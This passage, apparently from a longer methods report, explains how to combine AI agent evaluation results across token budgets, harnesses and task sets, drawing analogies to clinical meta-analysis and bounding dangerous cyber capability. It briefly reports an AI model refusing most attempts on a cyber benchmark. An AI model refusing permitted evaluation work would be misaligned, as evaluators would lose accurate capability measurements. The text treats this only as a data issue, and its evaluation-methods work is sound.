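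Only runs that the budget stopped are censored. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, give an example from a mathematics benchmark, in which one model answered the same question three times. It reached the correct answer after 1,478 tokens, gave a wrong answer after 3,032 tokens in another attempt, and was still calculating at the cap of 4,096 in the third. More tokens could have changed only the third outcome. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat right and wrong answers as *competing risks*, meaning events that each end the run and prevent the other. Let h₁(t) be the rate of correct answers, and h₂(t) the rate of wrong ones, among runs still in progress after t tokens. The probability that a run is still in progress is

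S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

A correct answer after t tokens contributes h₁(t)S(t), a wrong one h₂(t)S(t) and a capped run S(c).

Agents can also end a run by giving up or refusing. In the joint testing exercise, Model F usually gave up long before reaching its limit. In one set of runs, Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals in 106 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 117 attempts at Cybench. An analyst who labels such runs as censored assumes that they would have gone on to succeed as often as the runs that continued, which makes the extrapolated success rate too high. Evaluators should therefore publish the reason each run ended as well as its token count.

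The ceiling π is the hardest parameter to estimate. Strong evidence for a ceiling is a long stretch of the budget in which runs continue but hardly any succeed. Model E's results show this pattern, with diminishing returns before 1M tokens and almost no benefit from increasing the budget to 5M. B's last success came at 9.0M tokens, just under the cap of 10M, so its data neither indicate a ceiling below 50M nor rule one out.

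### Extrapolating from A and B

To get from 2.5M and 10M tokens to 50M, the analyst has to assume a curve. A common choice is the straight line for the log-odds from the covariate model, here without its random term:

log-odds of F = α + γx, with x = log₂(budget/50M)

As before, α is the log-odds of success at 50M tokens and γ the increase per doubling. A and B share both parameters.

A's budget gives x = −4.32 and B's gives x = −2.32. The log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.39 over these two doublings, so γ is 0.78, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 at each doubling. From B's budget to the target is another 2.32 doublings, and

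α = −1.39 + 2.32 × 0.78 = 0.42

This corresponds to a success rate of 60%.

To find the uncertainty, we write α in terms of the two observed log-odds. It equals 2.16 times B's minus 1.16 times A's. The variance of an observed log-odds is approximately 1/successes + 1/failures, which is 0.526 for A and 0.156 for B. The variance of α is therefore

2.16² × 0.156 + 1.16² × 0.526 = 1.44

and its standard error is 1.20. The approximate 95% interval for the success rate runs from 13% to 94%. The likelihood-ratio interval is almost the same, 13% to 95%.

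The eighty runs of A and B provide about as much information on this target as three direct runs with 50M tokens would. The estimate is also very sensitive to A's small number of successes. If A had recorded three instead of two, the extrapolated rate would have fallen from 60% to 48%, because better performance at the small budget makes the slope shallower.

Token counts narrow the interval considerably, because the timing of the successes within each study is also evidence about the slope. Suppose that A's two successes came after 0.9M and 2.0M tokens and that B's eight came at the times given earlier. The straight line for log-odds corresponds to a log-logistic distribution of the tokens needed, with a ceiling of 100%. Fitting this distribution with the censored-data likelihood gives 62% at 50M tokens, with an interval from 29% to 87%, about as wide as eight or nine direct runs would give.

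All these intervals assume the shape of the curve is correct. The table shows other curves that pass exactly through A's 5% and B's 20%.

| Assumed curve | Success rate at 50M tokens |
|---|---|
| Nearly constant chance of success per additional token (Weibull) | 71% |
| Log-odds rise in a straight line with log budget | 60% |
| Same form, but with a ceiling of 50% | 42% |
| Success rate itself rises in a straight line with log budget | 37% |
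| Log-odds form with a ceiling of 30% | 29% |

Each of these curves fits the two counts perfectly, so the counts cannot distinguish between them. The log-likelihood of the invented token data is only 0.7 higher with a ceiling of 30% than with a ceiling of 100%, which is far too small a difference to choose between the two. Yet the predicted rate at 50M tokens is 29% with the lower ceiling and 62% with the higher one. The interval from 29% to 87% does not reflect this uncertainty, because it comes from a model in which the system eventually solves every task.

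Outside evidence somewhat favours the lower figures. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added the same number of percentage points, which is the pattern assumed in the 37% row of the table. That row's interval for A and B runs from 10% to 65%. The pattern can't hold indefinitely because the rate would eventually pass 100%, but it describes the range AISI tested reasonably well.

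We can also test such extrapolations on published results, where the answer is known. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a vulnerability in real software, demonstrate it and repair it. The paper reports success rates on 615 tasks at several spending limits. The table below uses the rates at $2 and $5 to predict the rate at $10, only one doubling beyond $5, under two of the curves.

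| Model | At $2 | At $5 | Predicted at $10, straight line in log-odds | Predicted at $10, straight line in success rate | Reported at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 33% | 18% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% | 10.4% | 16% | 14% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.1% | 14.5% | 22% | 19% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.9% | 17.4% | 23% | 22% | 22.6% |

Both curves work well for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro but are too high for Sonnet 4.5, whose rate had levelled off. The log-odds line fails badly for Opus 4.5, whose rate rose steeply from a very low start, as the rate does between A and B. This is a small test on one benchmark, but it gives good reason to doubt the 60%.

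Assuming a plateau by default is no safer. On an expanded set of 920 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 37.9% with limits of $10 and 90 minutes, and on 62.6% in uncapped runs. An analyst who assumed that performance had plateaued at those limits would have underestimated the uncapped success rate by 24.7 percentage points.

Studies may also limit different resources. AISI limited tokens, Irregular limited turns, and Shi and colleagues limited both money and time. To put such studies on one curve, the analyst has to convert the units, and the conversion is rarely proportional. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that SWE-Bench Pro's limit of 50 turns corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and its limit of 250 turns to about 16M. Five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens, probably because the agent rereads a growing history at every turn.

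A direct test is often affordable. The average run under AISI's 50M-token limit cost about $10 in March 2026, so forty runs with harness 1 would have cost about $400 and given an interval about 30 percentage points wide, without any assumption about the curve. Extrapolation is worthwhile mainly when the target budget is far beyond what anyone can pay for, or when the model is no longer available.

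### Different follow-up times and doses

Clinical researchers face the same problem when trials follow patients for different lengths of time. A patient who is alive when a trial ends is a censored observation, like a run that reached its cap. Researchers usually combine hazard ratios instead of final counts. Here, a hazard ratio compares the rates of death among patients still alive.

In the septic shock trial from Reid's paper, mortality after 28 days was 34.9% on the new treatment and 43.4% on the old. If the hazard ratio is constant over time, it equals

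ln(1 − 0.349) / ln(1 − 0.434) = 0.75

Suppose a second trial follows similar patients for 90 days and 55% of them die on the old treatment. With the same hazard ratio, 45% would die on the new one. The difference in mortality would be almost 10 percentage points instead of 8.5, and the odds ratio would be 0.68 instead of 0.70, even though the treatment works equally well in both trials. The hazard ratio is therefore the quantity that the trials can share.

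This fails if the treatment only delays deaths. The hazard ratio is then below 1 in the early weeks and may be above 1 later, so a longer trial has a different average hazard ratio from a shorter one. The analyst can check for this by ignoring data after day 28 in the longer trial and comparing the trials over the same period. This is the clinical equivalent of re-scoring at the smaller cap, but its behavioural assumption is usually easier to accept because a trial's length has little influence on the course of septic shock in the first month.

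Dose-response meta-analysis combines trials that tested different doses. In its simplest form, every trial compares one or more doses with its own placebo group, and the log odds ratio at dose d is βd, with the same slope β for all trials. When a trial tests several doses, the errors in their estimates are correlated because each dose is compared with the same placebo group. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have an event on placebo, 15 of 100 on a low dose and 10 of 100 on a high dose. The two estimated log odds ratios then have a correlation of 0.40, and an analyst who treats them as independent counts the placebo group twice. A straight line may also be the wrong shape, especially if the benefit levels off or the highest doses cause harm.

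The placebo groups give these trials an advantage over A and B. If one trial has sicker patients, its placebo group is sicker too, and the difference largely cancels. A and B have no such comparison. If A's tasks happened to be harder than B's, the difference would go straight into the estimated budget effect. Evaluators can get the same protection by testing at least two budgets on the same tasks, or by publishing token counts so that others can re-score their runs. The model then gives each evaluator its own baseline and shares only the slope:

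log-odds of Fⱼ = αⱼ + γx

B's invented token counts provide such a comparison, with 3 successes in 40 at 2.5M tokens and 8 in 40 at 10M. The slope within B's tasks is 0.56 per doubling, compared with 0.78 between A and B. With the lower slope, the same straight-line extrapolation gives 48% at 50M tokens instead of 60%.

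## Combining studies with different harnesses and task sets

An analyst can re-score a long run at a smaller budget because the log records when each success came. Logs don't record how an AI model would have done with other tools or on other tasks, so the analyst has to estimate those differences by comparing studies that have something in common.

### The additive model

The simplest approach gives each AI model, harness and task one number. For AI model m, harness h and task i,

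log-odds of success = aₘ + ηₕ − dᵢ

where a is the model's ability, η the effect of the harness and d the difficulty of the task. If one harness's effect is 0.69 higher than another's, switching to it doubles the odds of success for every AI model on every task. Only differences between these numbers have meaning. Raising every ability and every difficulty by 1, for example, changes no prediction, so the analyst sets one ability and one harness effect to zero.

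Suppose two more invented evaluators, J and K, use different harnesses and different tasks, and have only Model 2 in common.

| Evaluator (invented) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | – |
| K | – | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

Model 2 did much worse with K than with J, so K's conditions were harder. Comparing Model 3's 40% directly with Model 1's 30% gives an odds ratio of 1.6, which understates Model 3's advantage. In log-odds, Model 3 is 0.98 above Model 2 in K's test, and Model 2 is 0.85 above Model 1 in J's. These add to 1.83, so the odds ratio between Models 3 and 1 is 6.2. The variances of all four log-odds also add, so the interval is wide, from 1.6 to 24.

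Model 2's drop measures the combined effect of K's harness and tasks. We can't tell how much is due to each, but we don't need to know that to compare the models.

### Which studies can be linked

What the analyst can compare depends on what the studies share. The table assumes that each study uses one harness throughout.

| J and K share | Comparisons the additive model allows between them |
|---|---|
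| An AI model | All AI models |
| Tasks and harness | All AI models |
| Tasks only | Combinations of model and harness, but not models alone |
| Harness only | None |

A shared harness alone is not enough to compare J's models with K's. If K's models were all stronger and its tasks all harder by the same amount, every success rate would stay the same, so the likelihood is flat in the difference in ability between the two sets of models.

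Software will still print an estimate for such a comparison if the analyst gives the difficulties a prior, but the data contribute nothing to it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own hierarchical model in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project with nine benchmarks, and estimated that the benchmarks' average difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.45 in log-odds. If we used that standard deviation in the prior for two unconnected task sets, the 95% interval for the odds ratio between a model tested on one set and a model tested on the other would extend by a factor of about 900 in each direction, before any sampling error.

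Real collections of results are sparse. For *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) gathered results from 30 benchmarks that cover 343 AI models and 221 harnesses, but only 745 of the roughly 76,000 possible model-harness pairs occur. They also had to standardise the names of models and harnesses, because a shared name links two studies only if both ran the same model or harness. Hardy and colleagues' data include 54 AI models, counting each reasoning-effort setting separately, and 13 harnesses. Nine of the models appear on every benchmark, which links the benchmarks to one another. Eleven of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark each, so the data can't show whether such a harness is good in general or merely suits that benchmark.

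### Indirect comparisons in medicine

Medical researchers use the same reasoning in *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials of several treatments when few trials compare any given pair. If some trials compare drug X with placebo and others compare drug Y with placebo, subtracting the two log odds ratios gives an *indirect comparison* of X with Y. The placebo is the common comparator, as Model 2 is for J and K.

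The method assumes *transitivity*, here meaning that X's advantage over placebo would have been the same in the trials of Y. If the patients in one trial are sicker than those in another, the difference largely cancels, as in dose-response meta-analysis. But transitivity fails if a drug's advantage over placebo is larger in sicker patients.

Researchers can check an indirect comparison of X and Y against trials that compared them directly. Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues (1997) did this in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, for two treatments that prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison strongly favoured trimethoprim-sulphamethoxazole over dapsone with pyrimethamine, with an odds ratio of 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). The direct trials showed a much smaller benefit, with a risk ratio of 0.64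 (0.45 to 0.90).

The two ratios are only roughly comparable, but if we treat them as comparable, their logarithms differ by 0.55 with a standard error of 0.34, and the test of *inconsistency* gives p = 0.11. This is only weak evidence that the two sources agree, because the data are also compatible with the indirect comparison exaggerating the benefit more than threefold. Averaging the sources gives a ratio of 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). This interval is narrower than the one from either source alone, but it depends on transitivity.

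This check isn't possible for J and K, because nobody ran Models 1 and 3 under the same conditions. Combining J and K requires a transitivity assumption, which here means that changing the harness and tasks shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount.

### Joining coding leaderboards

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used the additive model to join four public leaderboards for coding agents. The same model-harness pair rarely appears on more than one leaderboard, but individual models and harnesses do more often, so splitting each agent into its model and harness links the leaderboards.

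Ge and colleagues tested the model on held-out results and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column of the table gives the AUC of a model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones.

| Held out | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Additive model | Fitted to all results |
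|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Pairs of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.667 to 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 to 0.743 | 0.912 |

In the first two rows, the training data contained each model and each harness separately, but not together. The additive model ranked these runs almost as well as a model fitted to data that included them. Predictions for a new benchmark were much worse. No agent's results on the new tasks were available, so Ge and colleagues estimated difficulty from the tasks' descriptions, tests and reference solutions. The ranges cover three ways of making this estimate. This information is evidently a poor substitute for results from a model or harness that has attempted both task sets.

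These scores are weaker evidence that abilities and harness effects add. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the ability and harness numbers gave an AUC of 0.939 on held-out results, and taking the larger of the two gave 0.937. Under the second rule, a better harness doesn't help a model whose ability number is already higher, yet AUC hardly distinguishes the two rules. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can't show whether runs with a predicted success rate of 30% succeed 30% of the time.

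Sparse data also hide departures from additivity. In the analysis that joined all four leaderboards, 46 of the 72 harnesses occurred only once. If such a harness suits the one model it ran with, the fit attributes the whole benefit to the harness. Ge and colleagues caution that additivity may fail as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

### Testing additivity directly

A direct test of additivity needs at least two AI models, each run with the same two harnesses on the same tasks. Under additivity, switching harness changes both models' log-odds by the same amount. Any difference between the two changes is an *interaction*. With 40 independent runs for each of the four combinations, the interaction has a standard error of at least 0.63. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction multiplied the odds by about six, so two small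 evaluations can rarely show whether additivity holds.

Starace (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with five AI models, three harnesses and three attempts per question. GAIA's questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. One harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before executing it.

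The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the Level 2 questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater harness. This 28-percentage-point difference excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault at the provider, which mostly affected Anthropic's models with the two more structured harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the difference is 14 points. Sampling error aside, the true effect probably lies between these figures, unless the interrupted attempts would have succeeded more often than the completed ones.

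The same switch raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only from 69% to 75%. In log-odds, the change was 1.42 for Opus and 0.29 for Gemini. An analyst who applied the Opus harness effect to Gemini would have predicted a success rate of 90%, 15 points too high.

Starace tested for interactions across all five models with a likelihood-ratio test. The statistic, with 8 degrees of freedom, was between 81 and 122, depending on how the interrupted attempts were treated. This test gives each question its own difficulty but assumes that repeated attempts by the same model and harness are independent. If three attempts were identical, the statistic could be inflated roughly threefold. Even if the smallest value is divided by three, the result is 27 and the p-value is still below 0.001, so the evidence against a single harness effect for all models is strong.

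ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses. For example, it browsed the web in a different way and had no text editor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. That matters less for combining studies, because harnesses from two organisations usually differ in both their tools and their structure.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Once the interrupted attempts were excluded, this held for Anthropic's models at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The harness effect can change with task difficulty, even for the same model.

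*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of consistency in systems that search for better solutions to mathematical problems. The study compared 30 harnesses with equal budgets on 12 combinations of model and problem, and none was reliably superior across all 12. For example, occasionally returning to an older candidate solution helped in some combinations and hurt in others. The outcome was the best score in five runs, not a success rate, so this is only indirect evidence about additivity in log-odds.

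### A crossed model with interactions

Hardy and colleagues extend the additive model with terms for these interactions. In a *crossed* model, any AI model could in principle run with any harness on any task, and each pairing can have its own effect. For one benchmark, they write

log-odds = average + model + harness + task + (model × harness) + (model × task) + (harness × task)

Every term after the average is a random effect with its own standard deviation. The term "model × harness" is the extra advantage a particular model gets from a particular harness, and the other terms work similarly.

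The standard deviations determine how *reliable* a ranking is. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed averages that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. With n_T tasks and n_H harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of AI models is

σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MH/n_H + σ²_e/(n_T n_H)]

where M stands for model, T for task, H for harness and e for the remaining chance variation. The harness's own effect does not appear, because a harness that helps all models equally leaves their order unchanged.

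Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but not the third, because an AI model that happens to suit the harness keeps that advantage on every additional task. Using more harnesses is the only way to average out that advantage.

In a ranking of complete systems, each a model with a fixed harness, the same advantage counts as signal because it is a real property of the system. This is why Hardy and colleagues find reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for systems on the nine benchmarks, but 0.15 to 0.84 for models. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

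| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

On GAIA, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by only 0.007. According to the formula, raising the ceiling on that reliability from 0.325 to 0.75 would take about six times as many harnesses.

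These figures are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, had 13 AI models but only 14 model-harness pairs, so at most one model ran with both harnesses. The reliability of 0.375 for USACO must therefore depend heavily on the prior. Low reliability can also mean that the models are nearly equal in ability, which would make them hard to rank with any set of harnesses.

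A model's advantage on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. Hardy and colleagues analyzed all nine benchmarks jointly and project that spreading a fixed number of tasks across them, instead of drawing all the tasks from one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The joint analysis also helps explain why the additive model can predict so well even though interactions are substantial. The models' general abilities have a standard deviation of 0.78, and the interactions between models and harnesses, including those specific to one benchmark, have a combined standard deviation of about 0.66. Task difficulty within a benchmark varies much more, with a standard deviation of 2.41. Ranking runs accurately therefore depends mostly on estimating which tasks are hard, so an additive model can rank runs very well while predicting poorly how a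 particular model performs with a particular harness.

### Evaluator C's harness effect

In the running example, we want to estimate α, the log-odds of success with 50M tokens and harness 1. Evaluator C used harness 2, so its result estimates α + η, where η is the effect of switching from harness 1 to harness 2 for this AI model. C's 12 successes in 40 give log-odds of −0.85 with a standard error of 0.35. The straight-line budget extrapolation from A and B gives α = 0.42 with a standard error of 1.20.

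If η can take any value, every value of α fits C's result equally well, so C adds no information about α. If η is zero, C measured the target directly. A normal prior for η with mean zero and standard deviation s is between these extremes. C's result is then an estimate of α with variance 0.35² + s², and we average it with the extrapolation in the usual way.

| Assumption about harness 2 | Weight of C | Success rate with 50M tokens and harness 1 |
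|---|---|---|
| η can take any value | 0% | 60% (13% to 94%) |
| Prior with s = 1 | 56% | 43% (14% to 78%) |
| Prior with s = 0.3 | 87% | 33% (18% to 54%) |
| η is zero | 92% | 32% (20% to 47%) |

The estimate nearly halves between the first row and the last, although the data are the same. We can't determine from the data which assumption is right. The extrapolation and C's result differ by 1.27 with a standard error of 1.25, which is compatible with either no harness effect or a large one.

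Hardy and colleagues' results are a rough basis for choosing s. For one AI model on one benchmark, a harness's effect is the sum of its general effect, its effect on that benchmark and two interactions with the model. The standard deviations of these terms are 0.79, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.55, which combine to 1.24. The difference between the effects of two randomly chosen harnesses has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 1.75.

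That figure applies to a single task. Some tasks are nearly impossible and others nearly certain with either harness, so the log-odds of the overall success rate move only about half as much. This gives an s close to 1, which is a rough guess because the interval for the general harness effect alone runs from 0.06 to 1.74. Choosing a smaller value, such as 0.3, would require specific evidence, for example that the two harnesses are successive versions of the same software.

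More runs by C would not remove this uncertainty, much as adding tasks to a leaderboard doesn't remove the uncertainty due to its harness. If s = 1 and C found a 30% success rate in thousands of runs, C alone would still give an interval of about 6% to 75% for the target.

### A bridging run from C's logs

A bridging run replaces the prior on η with data. Suppose that, according to C's logs, 3 of its 40 runs succeeded within 2.5M tokens. If C's agent didn't adjust its behaviour to its budget, we can use this count to estimate how harness 2 would have performed under A's cap. Study A had 2 successes in 40 runs with harness 1, so the odds ratio between the harnesses is 1.5, with an interval from 0.24 to 9.8. In log-odds, the estimate of η is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.94. With so few successes, the data constrain η about as much as the prior with s = 1 did.

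The key assumption is that the harness effect, in log-odds, is the same at every budget. We can then subtract it from C's result at 50M tokens:

α = −0.85 − 0.43 = −1.28

This corresponds to a success rate of 22%. The same calculation can start from A's result at 2.5M tokens and add the rise that C observed between 2.5M and 50M:

α = −2.94 + (−0.85 + 2.51) = −1.28

The second form makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. C's two counts come from the same runs, so their errors partly cancel. The rise has a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.48 if the counts were independent. Adding A's variance of 0.53 gives a standard error of 0.91 and an interval from 4% to 62%.

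B's re-scored runs can improve the bridge. With the combined 5 successes in 80 for harness 1, the estimated success rate with 50M tokens becomes 26%, with an interval from 8% to 59%. This interval is narrower than the one from extrapolating A's and B's success rates. The estimate also doesn't assume a shape for the budget curve, because C ran with 50M tokens.

The bridge also corrects for any constant difference in task difficulty. If C's tasks were harder than A's by the same amount in log-odds at both budgets, the difference would cancel out of C's rise, and the estimate of η would describe the combined effect of C's harness and tasks.

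The assumption about budgets could easily be wrong. Two harnesses may perform equally well in short runs, while one loses track of earlier work in long runs. If the effect of harness 2 relative to harness 1 were 1 lower at 50M tokens than at 2.5M, the estimate would rise from 26% to 49%.

C's data give some reason for concern, because the log-odds rose by 0.39 per doubling of tokens in C's runs between 2.5M and 50M tokens, compared with 0.56 in B's runs between 2.5M and 10M. Extra tokens may help less at large budgets with any harness, or they may help less with harness 2 in particular. C's logs could help separate these explanations, because they also show how many runs succeeded within 10M tokens. If C's log-odds rose clearly less per doubling up to 10M than B's did, extra tokens probably help less with harness 2, and the bridge underestimates harness 1.

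Evaluators who can plan a bridging run should run both harnesses on the same tasks with the AI model they want to assess. Starace's results for Opus and Gemini show how misleading it can be to apply a harness effect measured on one model to another.

The log-odds estimated from 40 runs have a variance of 0.53 when two runs succeed, but only 0.10 when 20 do. Easier tasks therefore give a more precise bridge between studies, but the effect may differ on the hard tasks that matter, as it did for Opus on GAIA's two levels.

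If evaluators have the resources to test harness 1 directly with 50M tokens, C's forty tasks are a good choice, because comparing the results with C's earlier runs would also show how much the harness matters at that budget.

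## Judging a danger threshold from the combined result

A developer or regulator often wants to know whether an AI system's capability is below a dangerous level. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the decision, then identifying the threat, the capability it depends on, and the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. People should agree on this level when they design the evaluation, before they see the results. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability may lead to a harmful release, and one that is too strict may hold back a useful system.

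Suppose everyone agrees that the system in the running example is dangerous if it can succeed on 60% of the cyber tasks with 50M tokens. An attacker can use any harness, so the target quantity changes from the success rate with harness 1 to θ, the highest success rate that a capable attacker could get with 50M tokens.

### Results that set only a lower limit

With this target, each evaluator's true success rate is only a lower bound on θ, because A allowed too few tokens and C tried only one harness. The joint model therefore has the constraints p_A ≤ θ and p_C ≤ θ.

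If θ is 30% or more, both rates can take their best-fitting values, 5% and 30%. The profile likelihood is flat above 30%, so a θ of 99% fits the data as well as a θ of 30%. Below 30%, the curve falls because C's rate must be below its best-fitting value. A threshold concerns only one end of an interval, so we can use one-sided 95% limits, where the log-likelihood is 1.35 below its peak instead of 1.92. The lower limit for θ is 19%, and there is no upper limit.

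Pooling A and C as if they had measured the same rate gives 14 successes in 80, or 17.5%, with an upper limit of 25%, which is below the rate observed in C. If A included forty more tasks with 2.5M tokens and two more successes, the pooled estimate would fall to 13%, although we would have learned nothing new about what an attacker could do with 50M tokens.

Even the lower limit depends on the scoring. If an evaluator counts cheating as success, or the answers were in the system's training data, the measured rate can be higher than θ.

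### Bounding the shortfall

Let a study's *shortfall* be the log-odds of θ minus the log-odds of the study's true success rate. So far, we have assumed only that no shortfall is negative. To get an upper limit on θ, we also need a maximum shortfall for at least one study.

C's own success rate has an upper limit of 43%, or −0.30 in log-odds. Adding the maximum shortfall to −0.30 gives the upper limit for θ.

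| Maximum shortfall of C (log-odds) | Most that better elicitation could multiply the odds by | Best-fitting values of θ | Upper limit for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 30% to 41% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 30% to 54% | 67% |
| 1.42 | 4.1 | 30% to 64% | 75% |
| No maximum | – | 30% to 100% | None |

The claim that θ is below 60% requires the shortfall to be at most 0.70, meaning no better harness, prompt or fine-tuning could more than double the odds of success. Starace measured a change of 1.42 from switching Claude Opus 4.7's harness on GAIA's Level 2 questions. Although that was a different benchmark, the result shows that 0.70 needs justification.

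The last two columns separate uncertainty due to sampling error from uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting both. With a maximum shortfall of 1.0, unlimited runs by C could lower the upper limit from 67% to 54% if C's success rate stayed at 30%. Lowering it further would require evidence about elicitation.

Such evidence is often missing. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain agentic tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what likely attackers would do. One framework, which scored 50% on this criterion, lists prompt engineering,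 fine-tuning and tool use, but gives no empirical reason to think these are enough and does not connect them to attackers' likely efforts. An analyst can't tell from this list how large the shortfall could be.

### Noise in the highest result

One objection to using the best result as a lower bound is that the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. In the earlier example of five harnesses, each with a true success rate of 20%, the best result averaged 27.5%. Taking the highest of several lower confidence limits causes the same problem. A one-sided 95% lower limit has a 5% chance of being above the true rate, but if five independent studies have the same true rate, the highest of their limits has a 23% chance of being above it.

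*Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) deals with this by adjusting each bound for its precision before taking the highest. A simpler but more conservative method is to divide the 5% by the number of studies. With three evaluators, this reduces C's lower limit from 19% to 16%.

This bias makes a system look more dangerous than it is, so it could cause a false alarm but not false reassurance. Noise in the task lengths can similarly inflate time horizons. METR thinks the estimated lengths of most of the longest tasks in its suite are likely too high, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

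A second objection is that some decisions concern typical use. Suppose a company wants to know how often an AI assistant will finish a routine job with a fixed harness and 2.5M tokens. A specialist team's best result would overestimate this rate, while a study under the company's conditions would measure it directly. Ordinary pooling is appropriate for studies that match those conditions.

### A model of capability tests as lower bounds

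Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how far the highest detected danger may lie below the true level. They place all dangers on one scale and assume that a system at level yₜ never passes a test for a higher level. The *test sensitivity* r(y) is the rate at which tests detect danger around level y. If ŷ is the highest level detected, then

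P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The estimate is at or below y only if the tests miss everything between y and yₜ. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, except near the bottom of the scale.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The less sensitive set has a just under 0.1 chance of never detecting the crossing, even after the system reaches level 10. If sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 0.4 for the less sensitive set and to about 0.1 for the more sensitive one. If the threshold lies in that low-sensitivity range, each set has a more than 0.8 chance of missing the crossing.

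Finding nothing above the threshold is therefore reassuring only if the tests there are sensitive. Better tests below the threshold help track progress towards it, but they cannot detect that a system has passed it. These probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for real evaluations. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r(y) is difficult to infer from published results, and their model leaves out false positives. An analyst who uses it still has to justify the assumed sensitivity, much as the earlier calculation required a maximum shortfall.

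### Limits after no successes

When a study records no successes in n independent runs, the upper limit is the success rate at which this result would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For forty runs, the exact limit is 7.2% and the approximation gives 7.5%. The usual likelihood cutoff of 1.92 would give 4.7%, which is too low. A system with a true rate of 4.7% would record no successes in forty runs about 15% of the time. The cutoff fails here because the likelihood peaks at zero, the edge of the possible range.

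The limit holds only for the protocol tested. Evaluator B's forty runs had a success rate of 20% with 10M tokens. The first success came after 1.1M tokens, so the same runs capped at 1M would have produced no successes and an upper limit of 7.2%.

Kaur (2026) makes the same point about test inputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If failures occur only on a kind of request that is rare in the test but common in deployment, a test with no failures is almost no evidence about the failure rate in deployment. An analyst has to assume some link between the requests in the test and those in deployment.

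If three evaluators each record no successes in forty runs under different protocols, the combined result is 0 in 120, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.5%. That limit applies to the average rate across the three protocols, so the rate under one of them could still be 7% if the rates under the other two were zero.

Related prompts weaken the evidence in the same way repeated attempts do. Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses when none of 520 independent prompts produces one. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the limit would rise to roughly 2%.

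### How many runs a rare failure requires

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change our beliefs by comparing an elevated failure rate p with an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio for n clean runs is

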